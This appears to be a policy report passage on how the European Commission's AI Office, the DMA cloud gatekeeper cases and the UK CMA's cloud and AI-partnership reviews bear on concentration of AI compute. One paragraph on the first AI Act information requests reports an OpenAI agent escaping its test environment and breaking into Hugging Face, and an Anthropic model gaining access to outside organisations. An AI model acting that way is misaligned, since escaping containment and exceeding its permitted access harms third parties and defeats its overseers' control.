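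Reports from both developers and cloud companies would make cheating harder, because officials could compare them. Gan cites research showing that cloud providers can tell training from inference, so a provider could contradict a developer that reported a training run as inference. The revoked reporting rule would also have helped with the outside computers that worry Dean and Larsen, because it required owners to report any cluster of 100,000 chips or more. It would have missed a developer that rented 50,000 chips from each of ten companies and used them only for experiments below 10^26 FLOP.

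## The European Commission's AI Office and its cloud competition powers

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can order an AI developer to hand over a model for testing and can tell a large cloud company how to treat its customers. The British and American testing bodies can do neither. But the Commission's two powers come from different laws and mostly belong to different departments, and in 2026 it used them for unrelated purposes.

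### Two departments

The AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It is part of DG CONNECT, the Commission's digital policy department, which answers to Henna Virkkunen, the executive vice-president for technological sovereignty. The competition department, DG COMP, handles mergers and abuses of market power under Teresa Ribera.

Officials from both departments enforce the Digital Markets Act (DMA). The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position* (2026), which announced the provisional findings on cloud services, quotes both Ribera and Virkkunen but doesn't mention the AI Office. It names one partner, the Dutch competition authority (ACM), which supplied investigators but has no power to enforce the DMA itself.

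### The threshold for systemic risk

The AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning those whose abilities could cause harm on a large scale across the EU. It presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the revoked American reporting threshold. With H100s at 40% utilisation, reaching the threshold takes:

10^25 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds ≈ 7 million chip-hours

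About 3,200 H100s could reach the threshold in three months, so it covers developers with a few thousand rented chips as well as those with more than a million.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also decide to classify a model below the threshold. One criterion is the model's reach, and the Act presumes a high impact on the EU market once a model has 10,000 registered business users there. This is the criterion closest to market power, but classification only affects how closely the AI Office supervises the model.

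Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. They must also document the compute, time and energy used in training. The AI Office can demand this documentation, so it has a firmer right to compute figures than the British institute or the American centre. But the figures cover only the training of a single model. They exclude the chips that serve customers, and developers do not have to list who owned the hardware or how much they paid to rent it.

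### Powers and dates

The duties on new general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. In the meantime the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, published on 24 July 2026 as Regulation 2026/1744 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The amendment postponed the rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment, to December 2027 or later. The law firm Cooley notes that it did not postpone the rules on general-purpose models or the AI Office's powers. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

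Four powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, lists the article behind each.

| Power | Article | What the Commission can do | Known use by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information | 91 | Demand documents and answers | Requests to more than 30 developers |
| Evaluation | 92 | Test a model, with access to it if necessary | None |
| Corrective measures | 93 | Require fixes, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
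| Fines | 101 | Charge up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

The ceiling on fines is relatively harsher for small developers. It is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so €15 million is the ceiling for any company with sales of €500 million or less. A developer with sales of €50 million could in theory be fined 30% of its sales, though the Commission has to keep each fine proportionate.

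According to the European Parliament's summary, the Omnibus also gave the AI Office exclusive responsibility for AI systems built on a general-purpose model when one corporate group makes both, except in certain sectors that have their own supervisors. Google products that use the company's Gemini models are an obvious example. National authorities supervise start-ups that build on another company's model, and many of those authorities are behind schedule. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission who their single contact point would be.

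### The first requests for information

Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September, which is probably why some outlets say they were sent that day. The questions covered safety, copyright and training data.

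Over the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

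In October Virkkunen disclosed that the office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews story, says the companies had volunteered documents that the office found insufficient. It is unclear whether these were new requests or part of the August batch. None of the accounts mentions questions about chip ownership or cloud contracts.

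Legal experts disagreed about whether the AI Act covered the incidents. One difficulty is that its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but a developer could use the same exclusion to contest that.

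The office also has few staff for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect. That is about one person for each company that received a request. The British institute has more than 100 technical staff.

An order to withdraw a model is a serious threat only to a developer that wants to sell it in Europe. When Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations in September, the AI Office would have had little basis for demanding access, because the model was not on the EU market. A recall would also weaken competition, because there are so few frontier developers that most customers of a recalled model would move to one of two or three rivals.

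### Concentration in the code of practice

The AI Act does not name market concentration as a systemic risk. Its definition covers risks that come from a model's most advanced capabilities and affect health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Examples in the recitals include major accidents, the disruption of critical sectors, and harm to democratic processes and economic security. A company could own half the world's AI chips without creating any risk of this kind, because the danger would come from its market position rather than its model's capabilities.

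The code of practice the Commission published in July 2025 is a little broader. Signing is voluntary, but it is the simplest way for a developer to show that it complies. The code's safety chapter names four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. An appendix gives further examples for developers to consider, including risks from concentration of power.

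The first draft of the code, from November 2024, listed six main risks, including automated AI research and large-scale discrimination, which later drafts removed from the main list. Market concentration was not among the six, so concentrated power has never been on the list of risks that developers must always assess. Including it in the appendix has little effect, because each developer decides whether the risk is systemic in its own case, and the phrase could easily mean a small group using a model to seize political power. A developer is unlikely to conclude that its own market share is a danger to society. If it did, the code would require it to make the model safer, but not to give up any chips.

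The AI Act gives some protection to companies that build products on someone else's general-purpose model. They have a right to certain technical information about the model, and in August the AI Office opened a complaints channel for them. A developer could therefore face a complaint under the Act for withholding documentation from a dependent rival, but not for doubling that rival's prices.

### Designating Amazon and Microsoft

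The Digital Markets Act (DMA) deals with market position directly. It covers cloud computing, but the Commission had never designated a gatekeeper for that service, although Amazon and Microsoft were already gatekeepers for others.

*AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (Kirkwood, 2026) sets out the usual numerical test. A company needs annual turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year. The service itself needs at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of those three years. Amazon and Microsoft are far above the financial thresholds, so the number of end users was probably the obstacle. Cloud companies mostly sell to other companies under large contracts, and it is hard to count the individuals who use a bank's app or a hospital's booking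 system.

The Commission can get round this by investigating whether a service is a gatekeeper in substance. It must find that the company has a significant impact on the EU market, that businesses depend on the service to reach their users, and that its position is entrenched. On 18 November 2025 it opened such investigations into Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft's Azure. At the same time it opened a third investigation into whether the DMA can deal with unfair practices in cloud computing, according to the European Commission's *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services* (2025).

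The provisional findings of 25 June 2026 went against both companies. The Commission thought that their capacity and investment had significantly outpaced those of competitors, and that high switching costs kept customers from leaving. It also gave AI a large role in its reasoning, saying that customers increasingly chose a cloud for its AI tools and partnerships, and that AWS and Azure seemed to keep much of the extra demand AI created.

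On 8 December 2026 the European Commission designated Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act. It found that they are the two largest clouds in the EU, have led the market for nearly two decades, and use proprietary technical features that make it hard for businesses to leave. It added that heavy investment in AI reinforces these advantages (European Commission, *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*).

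Both companies are clearly large. *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* (Faisal, 2026) cites estimates that AWS had 28% of the global cloud market in early 2026, Azure 21% and Google Cloud 14%, and that together they hold around 70% of the European market. The global shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of between about 1,420 and 1,890, depending on how the remaining 37% divides, so the market could fall on either side of the American threshold for high concentration. The claims about AI are harder to assess because the Commission has published its conclusions but not the evidence from customers and rivals behind them.

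Korinek and Vipra doubted that the DMA could address AI in time. The case took almost 13 months, and the companies have six more, until June 2027, to comply. That is quick for competition enforcement, because the Commission did not have to wait three years for the numbers, but slow compared with how fast the leading AI developers add compute.

### What changes for cloud customers

The legislators wrote most gatekeeper duties with app stores, search engines and social networks in mind, and only some fit a cloud service. The table covers the duties that matter most to a company renting compute.

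| DMA duty | What it requires of a gatekeeper | Applies to cloud now? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switching, Article 6(6) | Let users change between software services they reach through the platform | Yes |
| Data portability, Article 6(9) | Let users move their data out continuously and in real time | Yes |
| Business customers' data, Article 6(2) | Don't use their non-public data to compete with them | Yes |
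| Termination, Article 6(13) | Don't make leaving disproportionately difficult | Yes |
| Interoperability, Article 6(7) | Give rivals access to the same hardware and software features | No, only operating systems and virtual assistants |
| Fair access, Article 6(12) | Offer business users fair and non-discriminatory terms | No, only app stores, search engines and social networks |

A gatekeeper that breaks these rules can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, more than three times the AI Act's maximum percentage for providers of general-purpose AI models.

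Under the rule on business customers' data, Amazon and Microsoft may not use information from the services they host to compete with those customers, a Commission official said, as Faisal reports. The rule could matter to AI developers because several of them rent chips from companies that build competing models. A cloud company can learn from a tenant's usage, for example, when a large training run starts or how fast demand for a new model grows.

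The EU's Data Act requires every cloud provider, whatever its size, to support switching, and bans switching fees from January 2027. GeekRadar's *The EU names AWS and Azure cloud gatekeepers* (2026) points out that fees are only one part of a move, and that the hard part is moving the application. A business that has built its software around one cloud's databases and security tools has to rewrite much of it for another, even if its data transfers safely and for free.

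Moving data may be the easiest part of switching cloud providers for an AI developer. Even the weights of a very large model, such as the 1.4 terabytes of Kimi K3, fit on a few hard drives. It is harder to find another company with thousands of linked chips to rent, and to adapt the code if the chips are of a different make. Data portability therefore helps only developers that can find such a company.

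### What stays the same

Designation under the Digital Markets Act doesn't require Amazon and Microsoft to give up any chips, and it doesn't limit how many more they can buy, because the Act has no rule on capital spending. The EU's investment in AI computing centres is a separate programme.

It also leaves the two companies free to decide who gets scarce chips. If Microsoft has a block of 50,000 new chips and three customers want it, Microsoft can choose the one that pays most, the one it holds shares in, or its own AI lab. The duty of fair access could have restricted this choice, but it doesn't cover cloud services. The DMA's ban on companies favouring their own products doesn't restrict it either, because the ban concerns how companies rank those products in search results and similar lists.

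The designation could indirectly affect who owns AI chips. If customers found it easier to leave, smaller clouds would earn more and could buy more chips. But many customers might go to Google Cloud, whose parent is already the largest owner of AI compute. Chip ownership would then become more concentrated even though the cloud market had become more competitive.

Under a stronger DMA power, the Commission can impose structural remedies on a gatekeeper that systematically breaks the rules, or temporarily ban it from certain acquisitions. A finding of systematic breach normally requires at least three adverse decisions in eight years. The power could in principle affect ownership, but this is unlikely before the 2030s for a cloud service whose duties start in 2027. Gatekeepers must also tell the Commission about planned takeovers of other digital companies, even small ones. That duty already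 applied to Amazon and Microsoft because of their earlier designations.

### The companies' objections

Amazon said it would challenge the decision in court, as Foo (2026) reports in *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU’s Big Tech gatekeeper rules*. The company calls the designation wrong on the facts and the law, and says it will deter investment in infrastructure, slow Europe's access to AI and raise costs. An appeal doesn't suspend the duties unless a judge orders a suspension. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, asked for a suspension after its own designation but failed to get one in February 2024. It lost the whole case at first instance that July.

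Before the decision, Amazon had argued that the cloud market could not be entrenched when so many others were investing in it. It cited an €11 billion data centre planned by the German provider STACKIT, projects by Google and Oracle, and the growth of neoclouds such as CoreWeave and Nebius. The neoclouds matter particularly to AI developers. But Google and Oracle are hyperscalers, and the new investment has not yet displaced the two leaders. Even with well-funded rivals, the leaders could keep customers who can't afford to switch.

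Amazon's legal argument is more serious. The DMA is meant for platforms through which businesses reach their users, such as app stores. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) argues that businesses don't rely on cloud services to reach European consumers. ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, says that by the Commission's logic the German software company SAP should also be a gatekeeper, since it had about €17 billion in revenue from Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2025 and probably has well over 10,000 business users.

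The Commission responds that businesses use AWS and Azure to deploy and run the services they sell to consumers. That is true, but businesses also use electricity to run those services. However, the legislators included cloud computing in the DMA's list of services, so they must have thought that some cloud company could qualify. The courts will have to decide how direct the connection with consumers needs to be.

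The Chamber would prefer the Commission to use Article 102, the EU's general ban on abusing a dominant position. Article 102 would require more evidence of harm, which is an advantage if the Commission has misjudged the market. But the Commission would first have to prove dominance, which it rarely finds in companies with less than 40% of a market. Article 102 would probably not apply to AWS unless its share is much higher in Europe than the 28% it has worldwide.

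Microsoft complained that regulators would distort competition by ignoring the growing power of Google Cloud and Gemini. Microsoft gains if a rival comes under the same rules, but its objection is a good one where AI is concerned. Google is present at every stage from chips to models, and the Commission's concern about AI reinforcing a cloud company's position seems to apply to it at least as well. The Commission presumably left Google out because of its smaller share of the cloud market, and could still investigate it later.

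### The third investigation

The Commission is still examining whether the DMA's duties suit cloud services, according to The Brussels Times' *Amazon and Microsoft face new EU rules over cloud dependency concerns* (2026). The inquiry covers practices that limit competition or treat customers unfairly. The law allows 18 months for this kind of inquiry, so the Commission should report by about May 2027. Ribera has said that cloud providers may face interoperability requirements in future.

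This investigation could matter more for AI than the designations themselves. If the Commission finds gaps, it can extend a duty from one type of listed service to another without a new law, such as by applying the fair-access duty to cloud services. A small developer would then have grounds to complain if Amazon or Microsoft refused it chips or offered it worse terms than a favoured partner. Officials would still have to decide what fair treatment means when there aren't enough chips for everyone. A queue, an auction and a quota for small customers could all arguably be fair, but they would produce very different results.

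Stronger duties would not force Amazon or Microsoft to sell data centres. To force a sale, the Commission would need new legislation, a merger case or the DMA's remedies for systematic non-compliance. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, considers competition enforcement necessary but insufficient, and also calls for public research capacity and enforceable rights of review.

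### Can the departments share what they learn?

Marciniak also points out that several competing models may all depend on the same cloud or chip supplier, so a wide choice of products can hide a concentrated infrastructure. To detect this, an authority needs to know which models matter and where they run. Within the Commission, this knowledge is split between the AI Office, which is learning about the models, and the officials on the cloud cases, who are learning about the clouds.

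EU law restricts how the AI Office and the competition department can combine their information. The AI Office may demand only the information it needs to check compliance with the AI Act, so it can't ask OpenAI about its rental contracts on the competition department's behalf. It also has to keep trade secrets confidential. The DMA requires the Commission to use information collected under that law only for that law's purposes, and the EU's antitrust regulation has a similar rule. The AI Office therefore can't simply use a document that Amazon hands over in the cloud case as evidence in an AI Act case.

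The restriction applies to using the information as evidence, and officials don't have to ignore what they have read. In *Dow Benelux*, a 1989 antitrust case, the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission may open a new investigation to check something it came across in an earlier one. It must then request the documents again under the law that governs the new investigation. Companies can also agree to let departments share their files, as they often do in merger cases, though a company under investigation has little reason to do so.

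The AI Act requires the national authorities that supervise AI systems to report every year to the Commission and national competition authorities on anything they find that may be relevant to competition law. Since the Omnibus, the AI Office has the powers and responsibilities of such an authority when it supervises systems that a corporate group builds on its own models. Read literally, those responsibilities should include the annual report. The report would not clearly cover the office's main work on the models themselves, which is where the compute figures are. The first reports under the new arrangement are due in 2027 at the earliest.

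## The UK competition authority's cloud and AI partnership cases

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has most of the powers that the AI Security Institute lacks. It can compel companies to produce documents, block mergers, write conduct rules for the largest technology companies and, after a market investigation, order a company to sell part of its business. British regulators began studying the cloud market in October 2022. By December 2026 Amazon and Microsoft had promised several changes, but neither faced a binding competition rule on its cloud services.

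### The cloud market investigation

Ofcom, the communications regulator, first studied the cloud services market and referred it to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) a year later, according to the CMA's case page, *Cloud services market investigation* (2023). The CMA issued its final decision on 31 July 2025. The decision's summary, *Cloud services market investigation* (2025), concludes that competition in cloud services is not working well. British customers spent £10.5 billion on these services in 2024, and their spending had grown by nearly 30% a year since 2020.

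The CMA looked separately at infrastructure services, which rent out raw processing, storage and networking, and platform services, which add tools for building and running software. It published 2024 market shares as ranges.

| Provider | Infrastructure services (%) | Platform services (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 30–40 | 20–30 |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | 30–40 | 10–20 |
| Google | 5–10 | 5–10 |

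Even the lowest infrastructure shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 1,825 (30² + 30² + 5²), just above the American threshold for high concentration. The highest shares give 3,300, before counting smaller companies. By this measure, the cloud market, which the CMA defined as covering the UK and the European Economic Area, is more concentrated than the worldwide ownership of AI chips.

High market shares don't prove harm on their own, but the CMA also had evidence that Microsoft and AWS had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years, and that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year. As an illustration, the CMA calculated that prices 5% above the competitive level would cost British customers about £500 million a year. It did not find that prices were 5% too high.

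One reason customers stay with a cloud company is the egress fee it charges for moving data out. These fees most affect small customers and those who store a lot of data relative to their total spending. They matter much less to an AI developer. At a common list price of nine US cents per gigabyte, moving the 1.4 terabytes of Kimi K3's weights would cost about $126.

Technical differences are a bigger obstacle. A customer that moves has to rewrite its software and retrain its staff. Running one system across two clouds also adds delays whenever data travels between them.

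The CMA's third concern was Microsoft's software licensing. Many businesses depend on Windows Server and the database program SQL Server, which they can run on other companies' clouds. But the wholesale price that AWS and Google pay Microsoft for some products can be higher than the retail price Microsoft charges its own cloud customers. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), the CMA found that Microsoft could weaken its rivals this way and had an incentive to, and that competition had suffered. The CMA called this partial foreclosure, meaning that rivals can still compete but at a disadvantage.

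The CMA cleared two other practices. It accepted discounts for customers who commit to a level of spending because rivals could profitably compete against those discounts. Cloud credits, which give customers free or cheaper use of a service, might hurt small providers that cannot match them, but the CMA found no harm at present.

### AI chips in the cloud investigation

The CMA considered AI chips under the name "accelerated compute". It found that Microsoft, AWS and Google were strong, vertically integrated suppliers and that other cloud companies were significantly weaker. Yet it concluded that AI had not materially changed competition in cloud services.

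The CMA's reasoning depends on how it defined the market. A company that needs to run its payroll system has little use for a cluster of AI chips, so renting AI chips is not a substitute for ordinary cloud services. The CMA added that only a small number of customers, mainly AI developers, rented such chips. It therefore expected a provider's strength in AI chips to have little effect on the rest of the cloud market.

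That is a reasonable answer for ordinary cloud customers, but the few AI developers are the customers who matter most for compute concentration. The summary does not assess whether they can rent chips on fair terms, or what happens when their cloud provider also builds models. The CMA expected AI to become more important in customers' choice of cloud. In June 2026, the European Commission gave AI a much larger role in its provisional findings on the same two companies. The difference may partly reflect a year of newer evidence.

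### Voluntary commitments from Amazon and Microsoft

The group that ran the investigation recommended that the CMA's board consider giving Microsoft and AWS "strategic market status" (SMS) in cloud services. Oxford Law Blogs calls this an indirect remedy. The group could have issued orders itself, even drastic ones like the 2009 order by the CMA's predecessor that the airport operator BAA sell Gatwick and Stansted.

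The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) give a company strategic market status (SMS). The company must be very large and have substantial and entrenched market power, and a strategically significant position, in a particular digital activity. The CMA has nine months to decide whether to designate it. The CMA can then write conduct rules for the company, but designation doesn't impose any automatically. It can fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking those rules. The investigation group preferred this route because the CMA can revise the rules as the market changes, whereas a badly specified order would be harder to correct.

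On 25 March 2026, the board decided not to open the cloud cases for the time being. Its chair, Doug Gurr, who used to run Amazon's British business, took no part. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) lists what the two companies had offered instead.

| Commitment | Microsoft | Amazon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to move data out free when switching | 180 days, up from 60 | 180 days, up from 90 |
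| Fees for customers who use several clouds | No more than cost, including on its premium network from UK data centres | No more than cost, with a free tier on direct links |
| Direct links to rivals' data centres | AWS by summer 2026, Google by early 2027 | Google first, Microsoft by summer 2026 |
| Technical requests from rivals | A new process within six months | Existing channels |

Slaughter and May's *Competition & Regulatory Newsletter* (2026) describes these steps as non-binding. The CMA cannot fine either company for abandoning them. But both companies agreed to write their fee policies into British customers' contracts, so a customer who is wrongly billed can point to the contract.

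The CMA reviewed progress on 16 October. *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that both companies had dropped the fees for leaving and begun connecting their data centres directly to rivals'. The CMA still wanted customers to have an easier way to manage logins and access across clouds. In November it followed up with a questionnaire for cloud developers about access management and Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines (CMA, *Business software and cloud services*, 2026). The CMA plans another update in spring 2027. A full SMS investigation into cloud remains possible, according to Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026).

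The commitments cover moving data and connecting systems, but not the price of AI chips, how long customers wait for them, or who gets them first in a shortage.

### The case on Microsoft's business software

The board chose to start with software because it had seen no material progress on licensing and Microsoft was rapidly adding AI to programs that most British offices already use. The case opened on 14 May 2026 and was the CMA's fourth SMS investigation. In the first three, the CMA designated Apple and Google for their mobile platforms and Google for search.

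On 16 October the CMA proposed to designate Microsoft. The designation would cover office software, the Windows operating systems for PCs and servers, databases, and security software. The consultation closed on 13 November and the CMA published the responses on 2 December, but it has not yet decided whether to make the designation (CMA, *Proposed decision*, 2026). The legal deadline for a decision is 13 February 2027.

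EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026) reports that Google backed the proposal and warned that restrictive licences could raise prices. Google pays for those licences, so it would gain directly. The Open Cloud Coalition, a trade group that includes Google, cited an estimate by the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, that Microsoft's licensing costs the British public sector around £60 million a year. An anonymous provider of AI services (2026) had supported the case in June and asked the CMA to include the AI functions that Microsoft embeds in its products.

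Microsoft objected that the proposal was too broad and treated commercial success as entrenched power. In June it had argued that all five kinds of software faced intense competition, and that the CMA's findings on cloud licensing had become even more out of date. In October it also welcomed what it called a finding that its cloud position did not warrant designation. That reading seems too generous, since the board had only given another case priority and said it might return to cloud.

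### From software licences to compute

None of the five activities is the supply of compute, so any effect on compute would be indirect. For example, the CMA could designate Microsoft and then stop it from charging AWS and Google more for Windows Server than it charges its own cloud customers. A hospital that runs its records on Windows could then move to AWS without paying extra for Windows Server, and AWS might spend some of the added revenue on AI chips.

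That would move revenue from one hyperscaler to another. Smaller cloud providers might also benefit if the CMA extended the rule to them, but its findings on licensing concerned AWS and Google. AI developers would save little on computing costs, because nearly all large AI clusters run on Linux, which is free.

The case could affect developers more through office software. According to Stanciuc, the CMA wants to check early whether customers can freely choose AI tools other than Microsoft's Copilot. If a law firm could use Claude inside Word as easily as Copilot, Anthropic would have a better chance of winning its business, but Anthropic would probably spend much of the extra revenue renting chips from the same large clouds.

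The board paper also leaves some remedies to ministers rather than the CMA, such as sponsoring British computing capacity or deciding how dependent the country should be on foreign technology.

### When a partnership counts as a merger

A cloud company can gain influence over an AI developer by investing in it, supplying the chips it uses, or both. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review such a deal only if it passes tests of control and size.

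1. One company must gain a level of control over another that it did not have before. Macfarlanes' *Open and shut lessons from the CMA's Microsoft OpenAI merger inquiry* sets out the three levels. Material influence is the lowest and means being able to affect the other company's policy. With de facto control, a company decides that policy in practice. Legal control normally requires a majority of the votes.

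2. The deal must be large enough. Until the end of 2024 this meant that the target had UK turnover above £70 million, or that the deal created or increased a combined share of at least 25% in the supply of some product. In January 2025 the turnover threshold rose to £100 million. Parliament also added a test for buyers that have a share of at least 33% and UK turnover above £350 million, even if the target sells something different.

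A deal must pass both tests before the CMA considers whether it would substantially reduce competition. The CMA examined five AI deals in 2024 and early 2025.

| Deal | Decision | Result | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft and Mistral AI | May 2024 | Not a reviewable merger | Microsoft had no material influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | A merger, cleared | Inflection was not a strong competitor |
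| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Not a reviewable merger | Too little UK turnover and too small a share of supply |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Not a reviewable merger | Google had no material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Not a reviewable merger | Microsoft's level of control had not changed |

The Inflection decision shows that merger law can cover a deal in which the buyer acquires no shares. The CMA treated Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff and licensing of its technology as the purchase of a business. Amazon's investment in Anthropic did not qualify for review because Anthropic was still too small in Britain, so the CMA did not need to decide how much influence Amazon had. The size test added in 2025 would make that outcome less likely now, though a deal would still qualify only if Amazon gained a new level of control.

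### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and its total investment later grew to more than $13 billion. The CMA invited comments on the partnership on 8 December 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and then reinstated him with Microsoft's support. The CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) records that the authority formally opened the case on 4 March 2025, almost 15 months after inviting comments, and closed it the next day.

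The CMA concluded that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019. It normally has four months to challenge a completed deal after the main facts become public, so it was too late to review the 2019 change. It could act only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control. Verdict's *CMA closes investigation into Microsoft-OpenAI partnership* reports that officials examined Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, its role in OpenAI's governance, its supply of computing resources and its rights to intellectual property. They decided that Microsoft had not gained de facto control.

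In January 2025, during the CMA's investigation, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity in return for a right of first refusal, which let OpenAI go elsewhere if Microsoft declined. The CMA's decision took recent developments into account. A decision a year earlier might have been less favourable to Microsoft, though the CMA would still have had to show that Microsoft in effect controlled OpenAI.

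TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reports that critics suspect government pressure to favour economic growth influenced the result. The timing is suggestive, since ministers had replaced the CMA's chair with Gurr six weeks earlier, but the legal reasoning makes sense without a political explanation. The CMA also cautioned that its decision was not "a finding that no competition concerns arise" from the partnership, according to National Technology's *UK competition regulator drops probe into Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*.

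The case illustrates a gap in merger control. Once a company has material influence over a developer, it can invest billions more and supply more of the chips the developer uses without triggering a new review, as long as it stays below de facto control. A cloud contract without an investment is even less likely to meet the test for review, because depending on a supplier, even for all of a developer's chips, normally isn't ownership. The CMA would have to show that the supplier also affects the developer's policy. A minority shareholder can make this harder to show by accepting non-voting shares, as Google did in Anthropic.

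### The Federal Trade Commission's report

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) avoided this problem by using a power that requires no merger. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships. A year later its staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, which covers deals in which the cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion.

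The staff found that the cloud companies had variously obtained rights to share in the developers' revenue, to be consulted on important decisions, and to have some degree of exclusivity. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud, so part of the money returned to the investor as sales. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for other developers to get computing power, raise the cost of switching clouds, and give a cloud company sensitive information about a developer it competes with.

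Ownership figures leave out these contract terms. The report is a study that did not find that anyone broke the law, and it came with no orders. Two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, supported publishing the facts but objected to parts of the discussion of possible harms. Ferguson became the FTC's chairman days later. According to press reports, the agency continued a broad antitrust investigation of Microsoft that had begun under his predecessor and included cloud licensing and AI. By early 2026, the investigation had not led to a public complaint.

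### Too slow or too early?

Critics' first objection is that the CMA is too slow. If it opens a cloud case after its spring 2027 update and takes the full nine months, it could designate AWS or Microsoft in early 2028, more than five years after Ofcom began examining the market. It would then have to consult on the rules. OpenAI's data-centre capacity grew more than ninefold in two of those years. Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* (2026) asks whether the CMA is making too little use of its new powers.

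The CMA's answer to this complaint is voluntary commitments, which companies can adopt within months. Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments* (2026) calls the cloud settlement exceptional. Amazon and Microsoft made their offers before the CMA had opened a case, whereas Apple and Google made theirs after designation. Mark Boost, the head of the British cloud company Civo, said in IT Pro's *Microsoft, Amazon cloud practice changes spark mixed industry reaction* that arrangements outside the SMS system would have no real impact. Civo competes with both companies and would benefit from stricter rules, but the CMA itself found six months later that important barriers remained. Its only means of getting more from the companies is the threat of a formal case.

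Others think intervention would be premature. In its *Comments to CMA Regarding Its Strategic Market Status Investigation* (2026), ITIF praises the decision not to open a cloud case and considers even the software investigation too broad. Recent history gives this view some support. xAI reached the frontier within a year and a half, open-weight models follow the leaders within months, and OpenAI found several new cloud suppliers without a regulator ordering Microsoft to release it. The CMA also expects AI coding agents to make switching clouds somewhat easier, which would weaken a technical barrier the regulator has struggled to remove.

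But most of this evidence is about competition between models rather than between cloud providers. OpenAI's freedom to sign with Oracle and Google doesn't mean that a developer with 50 employees can get the same chips. The 30% rise in rental prices in early 2026 doesn't prove that competition between providers is weak, since a shortage would raise prices even in a competitive market.

The narrow use of these tools so far is a more serious problem than their speed. If Amazon and Microsoft had made every promised change in 2022, AI developers would still have waited for chips, although they would have paid less to move data. But a conduct rule can require a designated company to trade on fair and reasonable terms and not to discriminate, so the CMA could in principle write one about access to AI chips.

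To use that power, the CMA would first have to show entrenched market power in renting out AI chips. This would be difficult now because neoclouds are growing quickly and most large clusters are outside Britain. The CMA could still use its information powers to ask AWS, Microsoft and Google what they charge for AI chips, how long customers wait for them, and which contracts are exclusive. The answers would give both sides better evidence than they have now.

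### Sharing evidence with the AI Security Institute

The CMA and the AI Security Institute have published no formal arrangement for sharing evidence. Neither the summary of the 2025 cloud decision nor the 2026 board paper mentions the institute, although both discuss AI. The CMA does have a standing forum with the regulators for communications, data protection and finance.

The CMA and the safety institute could each use what the other knows. When Microsoft hired Inflection's staff, for example, the CMA had to judge how strong a competitor Inflection was, and the institute's tests could help with such judgments. In its cloud investigation, the CMA collected data on providers' capacity that the institute has no power to demand.

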